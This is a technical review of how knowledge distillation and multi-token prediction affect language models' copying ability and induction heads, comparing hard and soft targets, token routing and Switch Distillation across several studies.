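The results for next-token prediction are less encouraging. With GPT-2-style models on an artificial grammar, the advantage of progressive distillation over distillation from the finished teacher shrank as the students trained for longer and as the loss included more of the tokens in each string. The loss included only tokens at the ends of grammatical units, and even the broadest version left some tokens out. Ordinary pretraining counts every token, so the advantage there could be smaller still. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that predicting every token already gives a model enough easy steps to learn from.

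### Predicting two tokens at once

Another way to change the target is to ask for more of the text. In multi-token prediction, the model predicts several future tokens from each position, using a separate output head for each. (An output head turns the model's vectors into predictions and is not an attention head.) With $n$ future tokens, the loss is

$$L_n = -\sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(x_{t+i} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) ,$$

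where $p_i$ is the prediction of output head $i$. All the targets are hard, and there is no teacher. After training, the model can generate text with the first output head alone.

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, tested directly whether multi-token prediction helps models learn to copy. They trained models of 1 million to 1 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on children's stories. In 100 test stories, they replaced the characters' names with random two-token names. Predicting the first token of a name depends partly on understanding the story, since the model has to work out which character comes next. Once the name has appeared in the story, predicting its second token from the first only requires copying.

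Models with up to 30 million parameters copied much better when they were trained to predict two tokens instead of one. Some of the small next-token models learned almost no copying. At 100 million parameters and above, the advantage disappeared. Gloeckle and colleagues add that once a model has learned to copy, predicting two tokens worsens performance on this test.

The researchers think the extra target teaches a model to move information between positions. Just before a repeated name, a next-token model has to predict only the first token. A two-token model also has to predict the second, so it must already retrieve the whole name from the earlier text. This gives the attention heads an additional training signal for finding the earlier occurrence. Once the model can do this, the extra target no longer improves copying and takes up some of the model's capacity.

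Results with different training data support this explanation. When the researchers trained on a mixture of 90% books and 10% children's stories, copying developed earlier and reached a higher level. The advantage of predicting two tokens then disappeared in all but the two smallest models. Most of the small models were therefore large enough to copy, but training on children's stories had held them back.

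This experiment is also relevant to whether a training target can prevent copying or only delay it. Gloeckle and colleagues trained for up to 90 passes through the data and used each model's best test result, so the weak next-token models never caught up, even in a long run. With so much repetition, they may have memorized the stories instead of learning to copy, so new data might still have helped them. The researchers did only two runs per setting and measured accuracy rather than attention patterns.

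Faster learning did not always lead to a better finished model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model that predicted two tokens was ahead of the next-token model after 200 billion training tokens but behind it after 500 billion. Gloeckle and colleagues interpret both this result and the copying results as signs that the extra target helps while an ability is forming and hurts performance afterward.

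As models grew, multi-token prediction helped more on programming tests but stopped helping with copying, so copying probably doesn't explain why developers use the method in large models. The gain in copying is an exception for small models, which generally struggle with multi-token prediction, as Aynetdinov and Akbik note in *Babies Learn to Look Ahead*.

### Later tests of multi-token prediction

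Later work has looked at planning and general performance more than at copying. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested small transformers on lists of connections that formed two paths from a common starting point. The model had to write out the path that led to a given end point. Models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they were given, while models trained to predict two tokens reached 100% with half a million examples.

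Only the first step of the path requires a choice. After that, the model can find the current point in the list and write down the point it leads to, which is much like copying with an induction head. A model that follows the connections correctly but guesses the first step would score 50%, so the next-token models had probably learned to copy, but they could not look ahead.

The explanation may still matter for copying. In a simplified two-layer model, Huang and colleagues prove that the extra target gives the first layer a training signal that doesn't depend on what the second layer has learned. The first layer learns to attend to the end point, and the second then finds the point that leads to it. A copying circuit also needs parts in two layers, and Singh and colleagues found that it forms sooner when one part is already in place. An extra target that trained the previous-token head directly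 might also make the circuit form sooner, but this experiment did not test that.

Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, combined multi-token prediction with soft targets in models of 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Each model predicted the next token and the three after it. For those three, Teoh replaced the hard target with the next-token prediction that the same model makes for that position once it has seen more of the text, so the model acts as its own teacher. The matrix that produces the logits was still trained on hard targets.

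At 1.2 billion parameters, adding the three predictions raised next-token perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 10.57 to 10.89 with hard targets, but only to 10.74 with soft targets. Soft targets helped because a token several places ahead is hard to predict, so a single hard target is a very noisy sample of the tokens that could appear there. This benefit disappears when the context already determines the token.

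Teoh did not measure induction. The closest test was LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, a word people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. The largest model got 46.8% right with next-token training alone, 45.9% with hard extra targets and 46.5% with soft ones. Next-token training alone was also ahead at two of the three smaller sizes, by less than one percentage point. All these models had more than 100 million parameters, the size at which Gloeckle and colleagues no longer saw any benefit for copying.

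## One-billion-parameter models trained with and without a teacher

Ordinary text offers far more varied practice in copying than artificial sequences do, so experiments on artificial sequences cannot show whether soft targets harm a language model trained on ordinary text. Goyal and colleagues tested this with a teacher of 8 billion parameters and students of 1 billion. They trained the teacher on a trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. They trained students with and without the teacher on increasing amounts of data, including 125 billion and 500 billion tokens, up to the same trillion used to train the teacher. Each student was trained separately with its own complete learning-rate schedule, rather than taken as a snapshot from a longer run.

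The distillation temperature was 1, so flattened targets cannot explain any deficit in these students, though they might in the trigger-token task. Goyal and colleagues do not state the mixing weight for these runs. The weight matters because, if the teacher favors a common successor, the mixed target can give that successor more probability than the hard target's token at $\alpha = 0.9$ but not at 0.5.

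### Why the amount of data has to match

When a student trains on 125 billion tokens, this teacher has trained on eight times as much text and can pass on some of what it learned. That text may, for example, include kinds of copying that are missing from the student's own data. A distilled student could then copy better than a student trained without a teacher, even if the softer labels did some harm. When the student trains on a trillion tokens, it uses the same data as the teacher, which removes this advantage. Goyal and colleagues therefore treat this setting, which they call IsoData, as the fair comparison.

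The 8-billion-parameter teacher probably copies better than a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, so its errors at copying positions should be fairly small. That makes any copying deficit in the distilled student more surprising.

Training with a teacher also takes more computation for the same amount of data. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and computing predictions takes about two. Running the 8-billion-parameter teacher over the student's text therefore takes about 2.7 times as much computation as training the student. With the same total computation, a student without a teacher could train on almost four times as many tokens. Earlier studies found that distillation has no advantage when the student without a teacher gets this extra computation. Goyal and colleagues reply that developers can store the teacher's outputs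 while they train it, and that good text is likely to run short before computation does.

### The tests of reading from context

Goyal and colleagues used three kinds of test: questions about a passage (DROP and RACE), a search for facts in a long text (BABILong), and questions about passages that contradict known facts. Each requires the model to use the prompt, but each also requires something besides copying:

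| Test | Task | Other abilities involved |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | Answer questions about a paragraph | Often counting, adding or comparing |
| RACE | Answer multiple-choice questions from English exams | Understanding the passage and weighing the options |
| BABILong | Find a few relevant facts scattered through a long text | Ignoring distractions, sometimes combining facts |
| Counterfactual questions | Give the passage's answer, not the true one | Overriding a remembered answer |

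RACE is particularly insensitive to differences between models of this size. Guessing gives 25%. In Lu and Liu's experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens scored 32.7%, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on six times as much data scored 37.9%. If the extra size and data add only five points, a modest change in copying would hardly affect the score.

### The reversal at a trillion tokens

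The distilled students start ahead, and their lead shrinks as training data grows. At a trillion tokens, the distilled student is behind on BABILong and the counterfactual questions but still ahead on context-based question answering. Goyal and colleagues plot the scores at each data size but describe only these trends in the text.

The distilled student generally keeps its advantage, even when both models train on a trillion tokens, on standard benchmarks that depend less on the prompt, such as HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible ending for a short description) and general knowledge questions. The reversal is therefore limited to some of the tests that require reading from context.

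The shrinking lead is weaker evidence than the reversal because the student's lead could shrink on any task, whether or not soft targets hinder copying. As the student's data grows, the teacher's data advantage shrinks, and the student also becomes a better model with less to learn from any teacher. Training a second teacher on only 125 billion tokens and comparing students trained on the same 125 billion tokens would separate these two effects.

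The timing also makes a simple delay unlikely. If soft targets only postponed the copying circuit, the deficit should be largest in students trained on little data and disappear with more, but here it appears only at the largest amount. The teacher's extra data could mask an early deficit, but late formation still can't easily explain a deficit after a trillion tokens. Xu found that the circuit starts to form in OLMo 1B at 23 billion tokens. Even if a teacher doubled that number, the circuit would start to form less than 5% of the way through this training run. If copying is responsible for the reversal, the distilled student's circuit must have formed but stayed weaker, or the rest of the model must use its output less.

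### Two explanations that do not involve weaker copying

The counterfactual result could come from the distilled student's better memory. Suppose a passage gives Lyon as the capital of France. The copying circuit adds 5 to the logit for "Lyon" in both students, while memory adds 4.5 to the logit for "Paris" in the student without a teacher and 5.5 in the distilled one. If these are the only two candidates, the student without a teacher gives "Lyon" a probability of 62% and the distilled student gives it 38%. The distilled student answers incorrectly, even though it copies just as strongly, because its memory favors "Paris" more.

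Some evidence supports this possibility. Distillation raised the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, from 29.7 to 33.7 in what are most likely the same students. A useful control would be to first ask both students the questions without the passage, then compare them only on facts they remember equally well.

Stronger memory is a less obvious explanation for the BABILong result, because the answers depend on facts that appear only in the prompt. But the test also requires the model to ignore long stretches of irrelevant text and work out which facts matter. A distilled student could be worse at either task even if its induction heads were intact.

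Chance is harder to exclude because Goyal and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so we don't know how much these scores would vary between two students trained in the same way. The steady trend across data sizes makes pure accident less likely, but the reversal itself depends on one pair of students. It appears on two tests, but these are not independent observations because both tests used the same pair.

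### Reading tests on which the distilled student does better

In SQuAD, a model answers questions about a paragraph, and the correct answer is always a stretch of words from that paragraph, so the task is closer to literal copying than DROP or RACE. If soft targets seriously damaged copying, SQuAD would be a natural place to see it. But the distilled student had an F1 score of 55.3, higher than the 51.4 of the student trained without a teacher. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

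Goyal and colleagues do not say how much data these two models were trained on, but their other scores in the same comparison suggest a trillion tokens. The model trained without a teacher scores 64.7 on HellaSwag, while the models they trained without a teacher on 125 billion and 250 billion tokens scored 59.2 and 61.1. The SQuAD gain was therefore probably measured on the same students that showed the reversal.

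The gain on SQuAD is still consistent with the reversal. SQuAD's paragraphs come from Wikipedia, so memory and context usually support the same answer, and a student with better factual recall can do well even if its copying is slightly worse. The distilled student gains about four points on both SQuAD and TriviaQA. The counterfactual questions are designed to remove this help from memory, and the distilled student does worse on them.

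SQuAD scores from another group of students suggest that the mixing weight matters, or that the test is noisy. Goyal and colleagues trained these students on 125 billion tokens, with Llama-3.1-8B as the teacher, and counted only exactly correct answers. The student without a teacher scored 45.4, one with $\alpha = 0.5$ scored 45.2, and one with $\alpha = 0.9$ scored 53.4. If softer labels were the main influence on the scores, the student with $\alpha = 0.9$ should have done worse, since it had the larger share of soft targets. But the teacher was trained on much more text than the student, so this is not a same-data comparison, and with one run per setting it is unclear how much of the eight-point gain would recur.

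A more recent paper, *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026), also found gains in reading comprehension. It continued training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. After another 60 billion tokens, the model scored 29.8 on DROP without a teacher and 41.9 with a 7-billion-parameter teacher at $\alpha = 0.5$. A 13-billion-parameter teacher raised the score only to 33.1.

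This student almost certainly had working induction heads before distillation, so the experiment can show only whether soft targets weaken an existing circuit, not whether they hinder its formation. The teachers had also been instruction-tuned, or trained to answer requests, so the student may have learned from them how to answer questions of this type. He and colleagues count DROP as a reasoning test. Moderate distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall in students they trained from random weights on 100 billion tokens. Neither experiment includes a counterfactual or long-context search test.

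### No direct measurement of the induction heads

Goyal and colleagues infer damage to induction heads from the test scores and from the argument that, when the next token is certain, a soft target can at best match a hard one. They report no prefix-matching scores, attention patterns or head removals for the large students in the September 2025 version. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, they still single out the kind of in-context learning "modeled via induction heads" as impaired.

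Two measurements would make the inference much stronger. Prefix-matching scores would show whether the distilled student has fewer or weaker induction heads. Removing the strongest heads from each student would then show how much its BABILong and counterfactual scores depend on them. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) cites a similar test on existing models by Crosbie and Shutova, in which removing a small share of the strongest heads cut the benefit of worked examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. If removal hurt the distilled student less because it relied less on those heads, that would be good evidence for Goyal and colleagues' account.

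Both measurements require only access to the trained students, not new training runs. Scores from intermediate checkpoints would also show when the heads formed, which is the only way to test directly for a delay.

### The gain in varied answers

Soft targets also improved pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Goyal and colleagues trace this benefit to the same cause. Pass@k matters when a program can check the answers, because the model then needs to find a correct solution only once. It also matters for reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one.

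These students trained on 125 billion tokens with Llama-3.1-8B as the teacher. A further student trained without a teacher on twice as much data. The tests were school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and short programming problems (MBPP), with scores in percent:

| Test | No teacher | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.9$ | No teacher, twice the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1 attempt | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
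| GSM8K, 16 attempts | 23.4 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| MATH, 1 attempt | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, 16 attempts | 10.8 | 14.6 | 17.4 | 16.3 |
| MBPP, 1 attempt | 7.9 | 12.8 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| MBPP, 16 attempts | 31.6 | 41.0 | 40.9 | 39.6 |

On GSM8K, the student with $\alpha = 0.9$ is no better on a single attempt than the one trained without a teacher, but with 16 attempts it solves about 27% of the problems, while the other solves 23%. With 16 attempts it also matches the student trained on twice the data, which is better on a single attempt. On MBPP, the distilled students are also much better on a single attempt, so more varied answers cannot explain the whole gain there.

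The two halves of the trade-off come from different experiments, with the 27% and 23% from students whose teacher had extra data and the reversal on BABILong and the counterfactual questions from the same-data setting. The GSM8K gain with 16 attempts was smaller, from 31.9% to 33.6%, in what were most likely the same-data students, and both models scored about 4.3% on a single attempt. Some of the larger gain therefore probably came from the teacher's extra data. Cha and Cho reached a different conclusion about diversity, but they studied students trained on text written by the teacher.

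Goyal and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a prompt that has two possible answers, A and B. If A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, a model that always answers A is right 60% of the time however many attempts it gets. A model that picks A or B with equal probability on each attempt is right 50% of the time on the first attempt, but 75% within two attempts and 94% within four. Varying the answers helps only if the alternatives can be right. A model that split its attempts evenly between A and an impossible answer would reach 56% within four.

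They also derive the best prediction for a given number of attempts. If an answer has true probability $p$ and there is only one alternative, a model should give it the probability

$$q = \frac{r}{1 + r}, \qquad r = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(k-1)} .$$

For $p = 0.8$, this gives 80% with two attempts, 59% with five and 52% with 16. The best model reproduces the true probabilities with two attempts, and should spread its answers more evenly than that with more attempts. But if $p = 1$, the best prediction is 100% for any number of attempts, so spreading the probability only wastes attempts when the context completely determines the next token, as in strict copying.

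Flatter predictions alone don't explain why distilled students do well on 16 attempts, although the formula suggests they might. Raising the temperature when generating text also flattens predictions, so Goyal and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1. For a given score on one attempt, the student with $\alpha = 0.9$ generally did better on 16 attempts than the student with twice the data. The distilled student's predictions seem to favor better alternatives.

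In the same-data setting, the distilled student also matched or beat a model trained with multi-token prediction when given 16 attempts, in comparisons where the two had equal single-attempt scores. This comparison measures answer diversity and doesn't show which method is better for copying.

### A broader study with 24 teachers

Lu and Liu trained 1.7-billion-parameter students on 50 billion tokens of educational web text. They used 24 teachers, one for each combination of four sizes, from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, and six amounts of training, from 10 to 300 billion tokens. For each teacher, they tried six mixing weights from 0.2 to 1 and compared the students with one trained without a teacher.

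They measured perplexity on held-out text from the same source and on 11 other collections, and accuracy on 15 benchmarks. These are some of the average improvements with the best mixing weight for each measure:

| Teacher | Perplexity, same source | Perplexity, other text | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B, 10 billion tokens | −2.9% | −3.2% | −0.5% |
| 1.7B, 50 billion tokens | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% |
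| 8B, 50 billion tokens | +3.9% | +7.3% | +3.2% |
| 1.7B, 300 billion tokens | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% |
| 8B, 300 billion tokens | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% |

The second teacher helps the student even though both have the same size and training budget. The largest benchmark improvement comes from a teacher of the student's size with more training, not from the largest teacher. All figures are relative changes, so for a student that averages about 40%, +1.5% is a gain of roughly half a percentage point.

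The teacher with 8 billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens comes closest to the same-data experiment, but its training text was not identical to the student's. Lu and Liu drew the text for teachers and students from the same pool with different random seeds, so the teacher could pass on what it learned from text missing from the student's training data. The teacher in Goyal and colleagues' trillion-token experiment had no such advantage.

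Mixing in hard targets mattered most with weaker teachers, which make more errors for the hard targets to correct. With the same-size, same-budget teacher, removing them ($\alpha = 1$) turned a 1.0% perplexity gain on text from the same source into a 5.9% loss. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 50 billion tokens, removing them only reduced the gain from 3.9% to 3.0%.

Higher mixing weights made the training loss fall faster at first with every teacher, including those that made the student worse by the end of training. Soft targets therefore speed up early learning on average. Copying circuits form during this early period, but the faster drop in loss doesn't show that copying develops faster, because most of the early improvement could come from learning common words and phrases.

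The small benchmark gains call for some caution because Lu and Liu chose the best of six mixing weights using the same scores they report, which favors lucky runs. The benchmarks can also be noisy. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions where guessing gives 25%, the weakest teacher raised the student's accuracy from 24.5% to 27.8%, while a much better teacher lowered it to 22.7%. The perplexity gains are more convincing because they are larger and follow a smoother pattern.

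Lu and Liu repeated part of the study with 300 billion tokens for both teachers and students, using only $\alpha = 0.2$. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, benchmark accuracy still improved by 3.1% and perplexity on other text by 3.4%. There was no sign that more data generally reversed the gains, but the mixture contained little of the teacher's signal, and 300 billion tokens is well short of a trillion.

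The 15 benchmarks include no counterfactual test and no search for facts in a long text. The only reading-comprehension test is RACE, on which the student scored 32.7% without a teacher, 32.3% with the teacher of the same size and training budget, and 33.5% with the 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 50 billion tokens. So the study neither reproduces nor contradicts the reversal that Goyal and colleagues found.

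### Equal gains early and late in a text

Lu and Liu also looked at individual tokens, about half a million per model. They divided each text into four stretches, from the first 128 tokens to tokens 1,024–2,048, and found that perplexity improved by about the same amount in each.

This matters for copying because later positions have more earlier text to copy from. A distilled student that could not copy would do relatively worse at later positions. If perplexity falls by the same percentage at every position, the loss falls by the same amount at every position. For example, 5% lower perplexity lowers the loss by 0.051 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, so the in-context learning score, which is the difference between those two losses, stays the same.

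This is informative because the score changed by about 0.25 nats when induction heads formed in Olsson and colleagues' models. A student that never formed them would presumably miss most of that change, and its perplexity late in the text would be roughly 28% higher than it should be. Lu and Liu's students show no such increase. At the mixing weights that worked best, soft targets evidently did not prevent copying circuits from forming.

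Flat gains are much weaker evidence against a small loss of copying strength. Suppose a student gives copied tokens a probability of 90% instead of nearly 100%. This raises the loss by 0.105 nats at each copied token. If these tokens make up 3% of the first stretch and 8% of the last, the gain in perplexity would be only about half a percentage point smaller at the end of the text than at the start. Such a difference would be easy to miss among gains that ranged from about 2% to 9%, although Goyal and colleagues' argument predicts this kind of weakening. The analysis also stops at 2,048 tokens, a quarter of the length the students trained on, so it covers less of the long-distance retrieval that BABILong tests.

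Lu and Liu's division of tokens by difficulty fits that argument better. Distillation lowered perplexity by only 0–1% on tokens where the student trained without a teacher was already fairly certain (entropy below 2), but by 4–12% where that student's entropy was above 8. Lu and Liu take this as evidence that distillation does more than smooth the labels uniformly, because uniform smoothing should help most where a model is overconfident. Most of the successful students also became less certain on average while predicting better, which is consistent with more varied answers.

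However, even the easiest group is too broad to isolate copying. If Lu and Liu measured entropy in nats, a value of 2 corresponds to about seven equally likely tokens, so the group includes many predictions that are far from certain. It also includes word endings and fixed phrases that a model can predict without copying. A zero average for the group could result from worse predictions on copied tokens offset by better predictions on the rest.

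Another breakdown shows how much an average can conceal. Lu and Liu sorted tokens by whether the correct one was among the top ten predictions of the teacher and of the student trained without it:

| Correct token in the top ten of | Share of tokens | Change in the distilled student's perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Both | about 68% | almost none |
| Teacher only | 2–5% | 30–40% better |
| Student without a teacher only | 2–4% | 55–65% worse |
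| Neither | about 23% | about 10% better |

In the third group, the distilled student assigns the correct token a probability more than a third lower than the student trained without a teacher does. But if this group makes up 3% of all tokens, the difference raises overall perplexity by only about 1.4%, and the distilled student's gains on other tokens more than offset that.

Lu and Liu interpret the third group as harm from imitating the teacher's errors, but part of the effect probably comes from how they selected the tokens. They picked cases where one student succeeded and another model failed, so some of those successes were luck. A second student trained without a teacher, using a different random seed, would also do worse on them. Lu and Liu did not include such a student as a control. It would probably show smaller gains in the "teacher only" group for the same reason.

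The third group may or may not contain many copied tokens. Separating tokens that complete a repeated pair from all others in Lu and Liu's token-level data could settle this. Splitting the repeated-pair tokens by their distance from the earlier pair would also show whether any loss grows with distance.

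## Using hard targets on some tokens and soft targets on others

Soft targets can help most where many continuations are possible and least where the context determines the next token. A student might therefore learn best with soft targets on the first kind of token and hard targets alone on the second. Goyal and colleagues tried this method, which they call token routing, to recover the performance their distilled students had lost on tasks that require reading from context.

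### Dropping the soft target where the teacher is most certain

Token routing takes four steps for each training sequence:

1. The teacher predicts a distribution over the next token at every position.
2. The training program computes the entropy of each distribution.
3. At the 15% of positions with the lowest entropy, the program drops the soft target from the loss, so the student learns only from the token that came next.
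4. At the other 85%, the student learns from the usual mixture of hard and soft targets.

The method costs almost nothing extra, because distillation needs the teacher's predictions anyway.

Goyal and colleagues plot the results on the three context tasks but do not state the scores. The routed student did noticeably better than the ordinary distilled student on BABILong and the counterfactual questions, closing part of the gap to the student trained without a teacher. It did not improve on DROP or RACE, where the distilled student was already ahead. When they raised the share of hard-target positions to 30%, the routed student improved on only one of the three tasks.

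They also checked whether routing gives up the benefits of distillation elsewhere. The average in this table covers 14 scores on standard benchmarks:

| Test | No teacher | Soft targets everywhere | 15% hard only | 30% hard only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 32.80 | 34.05 | 33.98 | 33.50 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 51.4 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 52.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 29.7 | 33.7 | 32.2 | 30.6 |
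| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 64.7 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 66.4 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 6.7 |

With 15% routing, the student keeps about 94% of the average gain from distillation. With 30%, it keeps a little over half.

Other evidence supports the idea that teachers help most on uncertain text. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) sorts web text into portions of increasing entropy and trains a GPT-2 small student on each, with a GPT-2 medium teacher trained on the same portion. The distilled students reached the target loss in fewer steps on every portion, and their advantage was largest on high-entropy text. Because the teacher helped even on the most predictable portion, this experiment gives no reason to remove soft targets there. It measured only the average loss, though, which could hide harm at copied tokens.

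### How little the rule changes at most positions

When the teacher is nearly certain and right, its soft target is almost the same as the hard one. Yuan and colleagues measured a large teacher's entropy on training text that was about two thirds mathematics and code, and found it was below about 0.1 at 30% of positions and below about 0.5 at half. If these figures are in nats, an entropy of 0.1 means that the teacher gives its top token a probability of at least 98%. When that token is right, an equal mixture of hard and soft targets already gives it at least 99%, and token routing only raises this to 100%.

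Suppose instead that the teacher fails to copy, giving the copied token 40%, a common successor 55% and some other token 5%. Its entropy is then about 0.85, which would put this position in the more uncertain half of Yuan and colleagues' text. Token routing would keep the soft target here, where it does the most harm. Even a teacher that gives "Gym" 90% and one other word 10% has an entropy of 0.33, which is too high for a 30% cutoff on that text.

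Goyal and colleagues' teacher was much smaller and probably less certain, so their cutoffs may have been higher. But the rule has the same weakness at any cutoff, because it starts with the positions where the teacher is least uncertain. It can correct a teacher that copies well but gives the copied token slightly too little probability, but it does little when the teacher spreads probability over several candidates and favors the wrong one.

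The rule also doesn't single out copying, since word endings, fixed phrases and closing brackets have low entropy too. It removes soft targets from 15% of every sequence, whether the text has no repetition or consists mostly of repetition.

### What could explain the gains on context tasks

One possible explanation is the teacher's confident mistakes. Suppose the teacher is 99% sure at every position that the rule selects, and the mixing weight is 0.5. Removing the soft target raises the correct token's target from 99.5% to 100% where the teacher is right, but from about 50% to 100% where it is wrong, which is about a hundred times as large a change. If the teacher were wrong at just 1% of these positions, its mistakes would account for about half of the total change in the correct tokens' targets.

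Such mistakes could matter especially for the counterfactual questions. A teacher with a strong memory might assign "Paris" a probability of 99% after a passage in which France's capital has moved to Lyon. The teacher's entropy would be very low, so token routing would remove the misleading soft target and leave "Lyon" as the only label. Such passages are probably rare in ordinary training text, but each one would train the student to rely on the context over its memory.

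Small differences in the target could also add up late in training. Once a student gives the copied token 99% probability, a 99% soft target stops increasing that token's logit lead over the others, while a hard target keeps increasing it. Going from 99% to 99.9% requires increasing the lead by 2.3. If part of this increase comes from sharper attention, it could help on BABILong, because an induction head needs a higher matching score to pick out one position in a long text.

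The routed student might instead have improved on the counterfactual test because it recalled facts less well. It scored 1.5 points lower on TriviaQA than the ordinary distilled student, so the memorized answer "Paris" may have competed less strongly with "Lyon". Weaker recall would not explain the gain on BABILong, though.

The 30% result is weak evidence against all explanations based on sharper targets for copied tokens. That student had hard targets on nearly all the positions that the 15% rule selects, plus as many others, so it should have kept both gains. Perhaps the additional hard targets harmed something else that one of the tasks requires, but the two students may also differ just by chance.

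The rule may also reduce the weight of the selected positions. If the program drops the soft term and changes nothing else, the hard target keeps its weight of $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the training signal at a confident position is about half as strong as before. The program could restore the weight to 1, but Goyal and colleagues do not say whether theirs did. Without that correction, the rule would sharpen the labels for copied tokens but reduce those tokens' influence on training.

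Training a student with hard targets on a random 15% of positions would help separate these explanations. If that student improved as much on the context tasks, the gain would not depend on the teacher's certainty. Goyal and colleagues call their results preliminary and report no such control.

### Using the teacher only where it is confident

He et al. proposed nearly the opposite rule. Their method, Switch Distillation, uses the teacher on the 20% of tokens where the teacher's entropy is lowest, and hard targets alone on the other 80%. They designed it for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning in which the model is still trained to predict the next token, but on a smaller, more carefully selected dataset.

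They arrived at this rule by comparing their 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 students in mid-training with those that started from random weights. Both groups trained on the same mixture of web text, instructions, mathematics, scientific papers, Wikipedia and questions from Stack Exchange. Moderate distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall in the students that started from random weights. In mid-training it improved reasoning, but every distilled student recalled fewer facts than the one trained without a teacher.

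To find out why, He and colleagues examined about 108,000 predictions by each of three teachers, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They sorted the tokens in each subject area into five groups by the teacher's entropy. In every subject area and for every teacher, the higher a group's entropy, the less often the teacher's top prediction matched the actual next token. The teachers were much more certain on mathematics and instructions than on general text.

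By the end of pretraining, the students had learned 67% of the answers that the teacher predicted most confidently (the lowest-entropy group), but only 5% of those it predicted least confidently (the highest-entropy group). The facts left to learn in mid-training were therefore mostly ones for which the teacher's predictions were uncertain.

The researchers then calculated how strongly distillation pushes up the right answer's logit, compared with a hard target alone. For the highest-entropy answers, the push was about half as strong, largely because the soft target's weight was 0.5. When neither the teacher nor the student gives the right token much probability, the soft target contributes almost nothing, and only the hard target's half remains. If the soft target's weight were 0.9, only a tenth would remain. If the student already gives the right token more probability than the teacher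 does, the soft target pushes that token's logit down, so the total push can be even weaker.

These calculations concern the first tokens of factual answers, but the same arithmetic applies to a copied token that is hard for the teacher to predict. They therefore support the objection to Goyal and colleagues' rule, which keeps the soft target at uncertain positions, where the hard target loses most of its effect.

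### Why Switch Distillation works

Switch Distillation differs from ordinary distillation in its loss as well as its choice of tokens. It uses the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, s)$, where $p$ is the student's distribution and $s$ the teacher's. This penalizes the student mainly for giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher's distribution, so it favors concentrating probability on the teacher's most likely token. It also averages the loss separately over the teacher-supervised and hard-target tokens, then adds the two averages. The 20% of tokens with teacher supervision have the same total weight as the other 80%, so each teacher-supervised token has four times the weight of a hard-target token.

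He and colleagues tested these choices by changing one at a time, with the 7-billion-parameter teacher. The scores are averages over six reasoning tests and three tests of factual recall:

| Version | Reasoning | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Switch Distillation | 44.7 | 29.3 |
| Equal weight for every token | 39.3 | about 30.3 |
| Teacher on a random 20% of tokens | 38.2 | 28.5 |
| Teacher on 20% where its top prediction is right | 40.3 | 24.2 |
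| Teacher on all mathematics and instruction text | 37.5 | 28.0 |
| Hard targets on all tokens as well | 44.4 | 29.4 |
| Teacher's top token as a hard label | 38.3 | 30.6 |

The random version uses the same weighting but scores 6.5 points lower on reasoning, so the choice of tokens matters. The extra weight matters almost as much. Adding hard targets to the teacher-supervised tokens changed little, as expected if hard and soft targets are nearly the same there.

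More surprisingly, replacing the teacher's distribution with its top token lowered reasoning scores by over six points. The small probabilities the teacher gives to other tokens seem to be useful even when it is most certain. He and colleagues set the temperature to 2, which makes these probabilities larger. The comparison also changes the type of loss, so the missing probabilities may not explain the whole difference.

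### The two rules in the same experiment

He and colleagues also ran Goyal and colleagues' routing in their mid-training setup, with hard targets alone on the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, the results were:

| Method | Reasoning | DROP | Factual recall | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 26.1 | 29.8 | 30.3 | 56.7 |
| Soft targets on all tokens, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 36.1 | 41.9 | 29.0 | 53.9 |
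| Goyal and colleagues' routing | 32.2 | 36.8 | 28.6 | 54.0 |
| Switch Distillation | 44.7 | 49.6 | 29.3 | 54.9 |

DROP, one of the six reasoning tests, is the only benchmark here that clearly requires reading a passage. Goyal and colleagues' routing lowered the DROP score by five points compared with ordinary distillation. With the 13-billion-parameter teacher, however, it raised the score from 33.1 to 34.0, while Switch Distillation reached 45.8.

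Removing the soft target from 15% of the tokens reduced the gain in reasoning by about two fifths. That reduction seems far too large if hard and soft targets nearly coincide on those tokens, and the temperature probably explains part of it. He and colleagues apply a temperature of 2 to both teacher and student and multiply the soft loss by 4 to compensate. When the teacher gives the right token a probability close to 1, their mixed loss then pushes up that token's logit at least one and a half times as strongly as a hard target alone. Dropping the soft target removes this extra push as well as the teacher's information. Goyal and colleagues trained at a temperature of 1, where there is no extra push.

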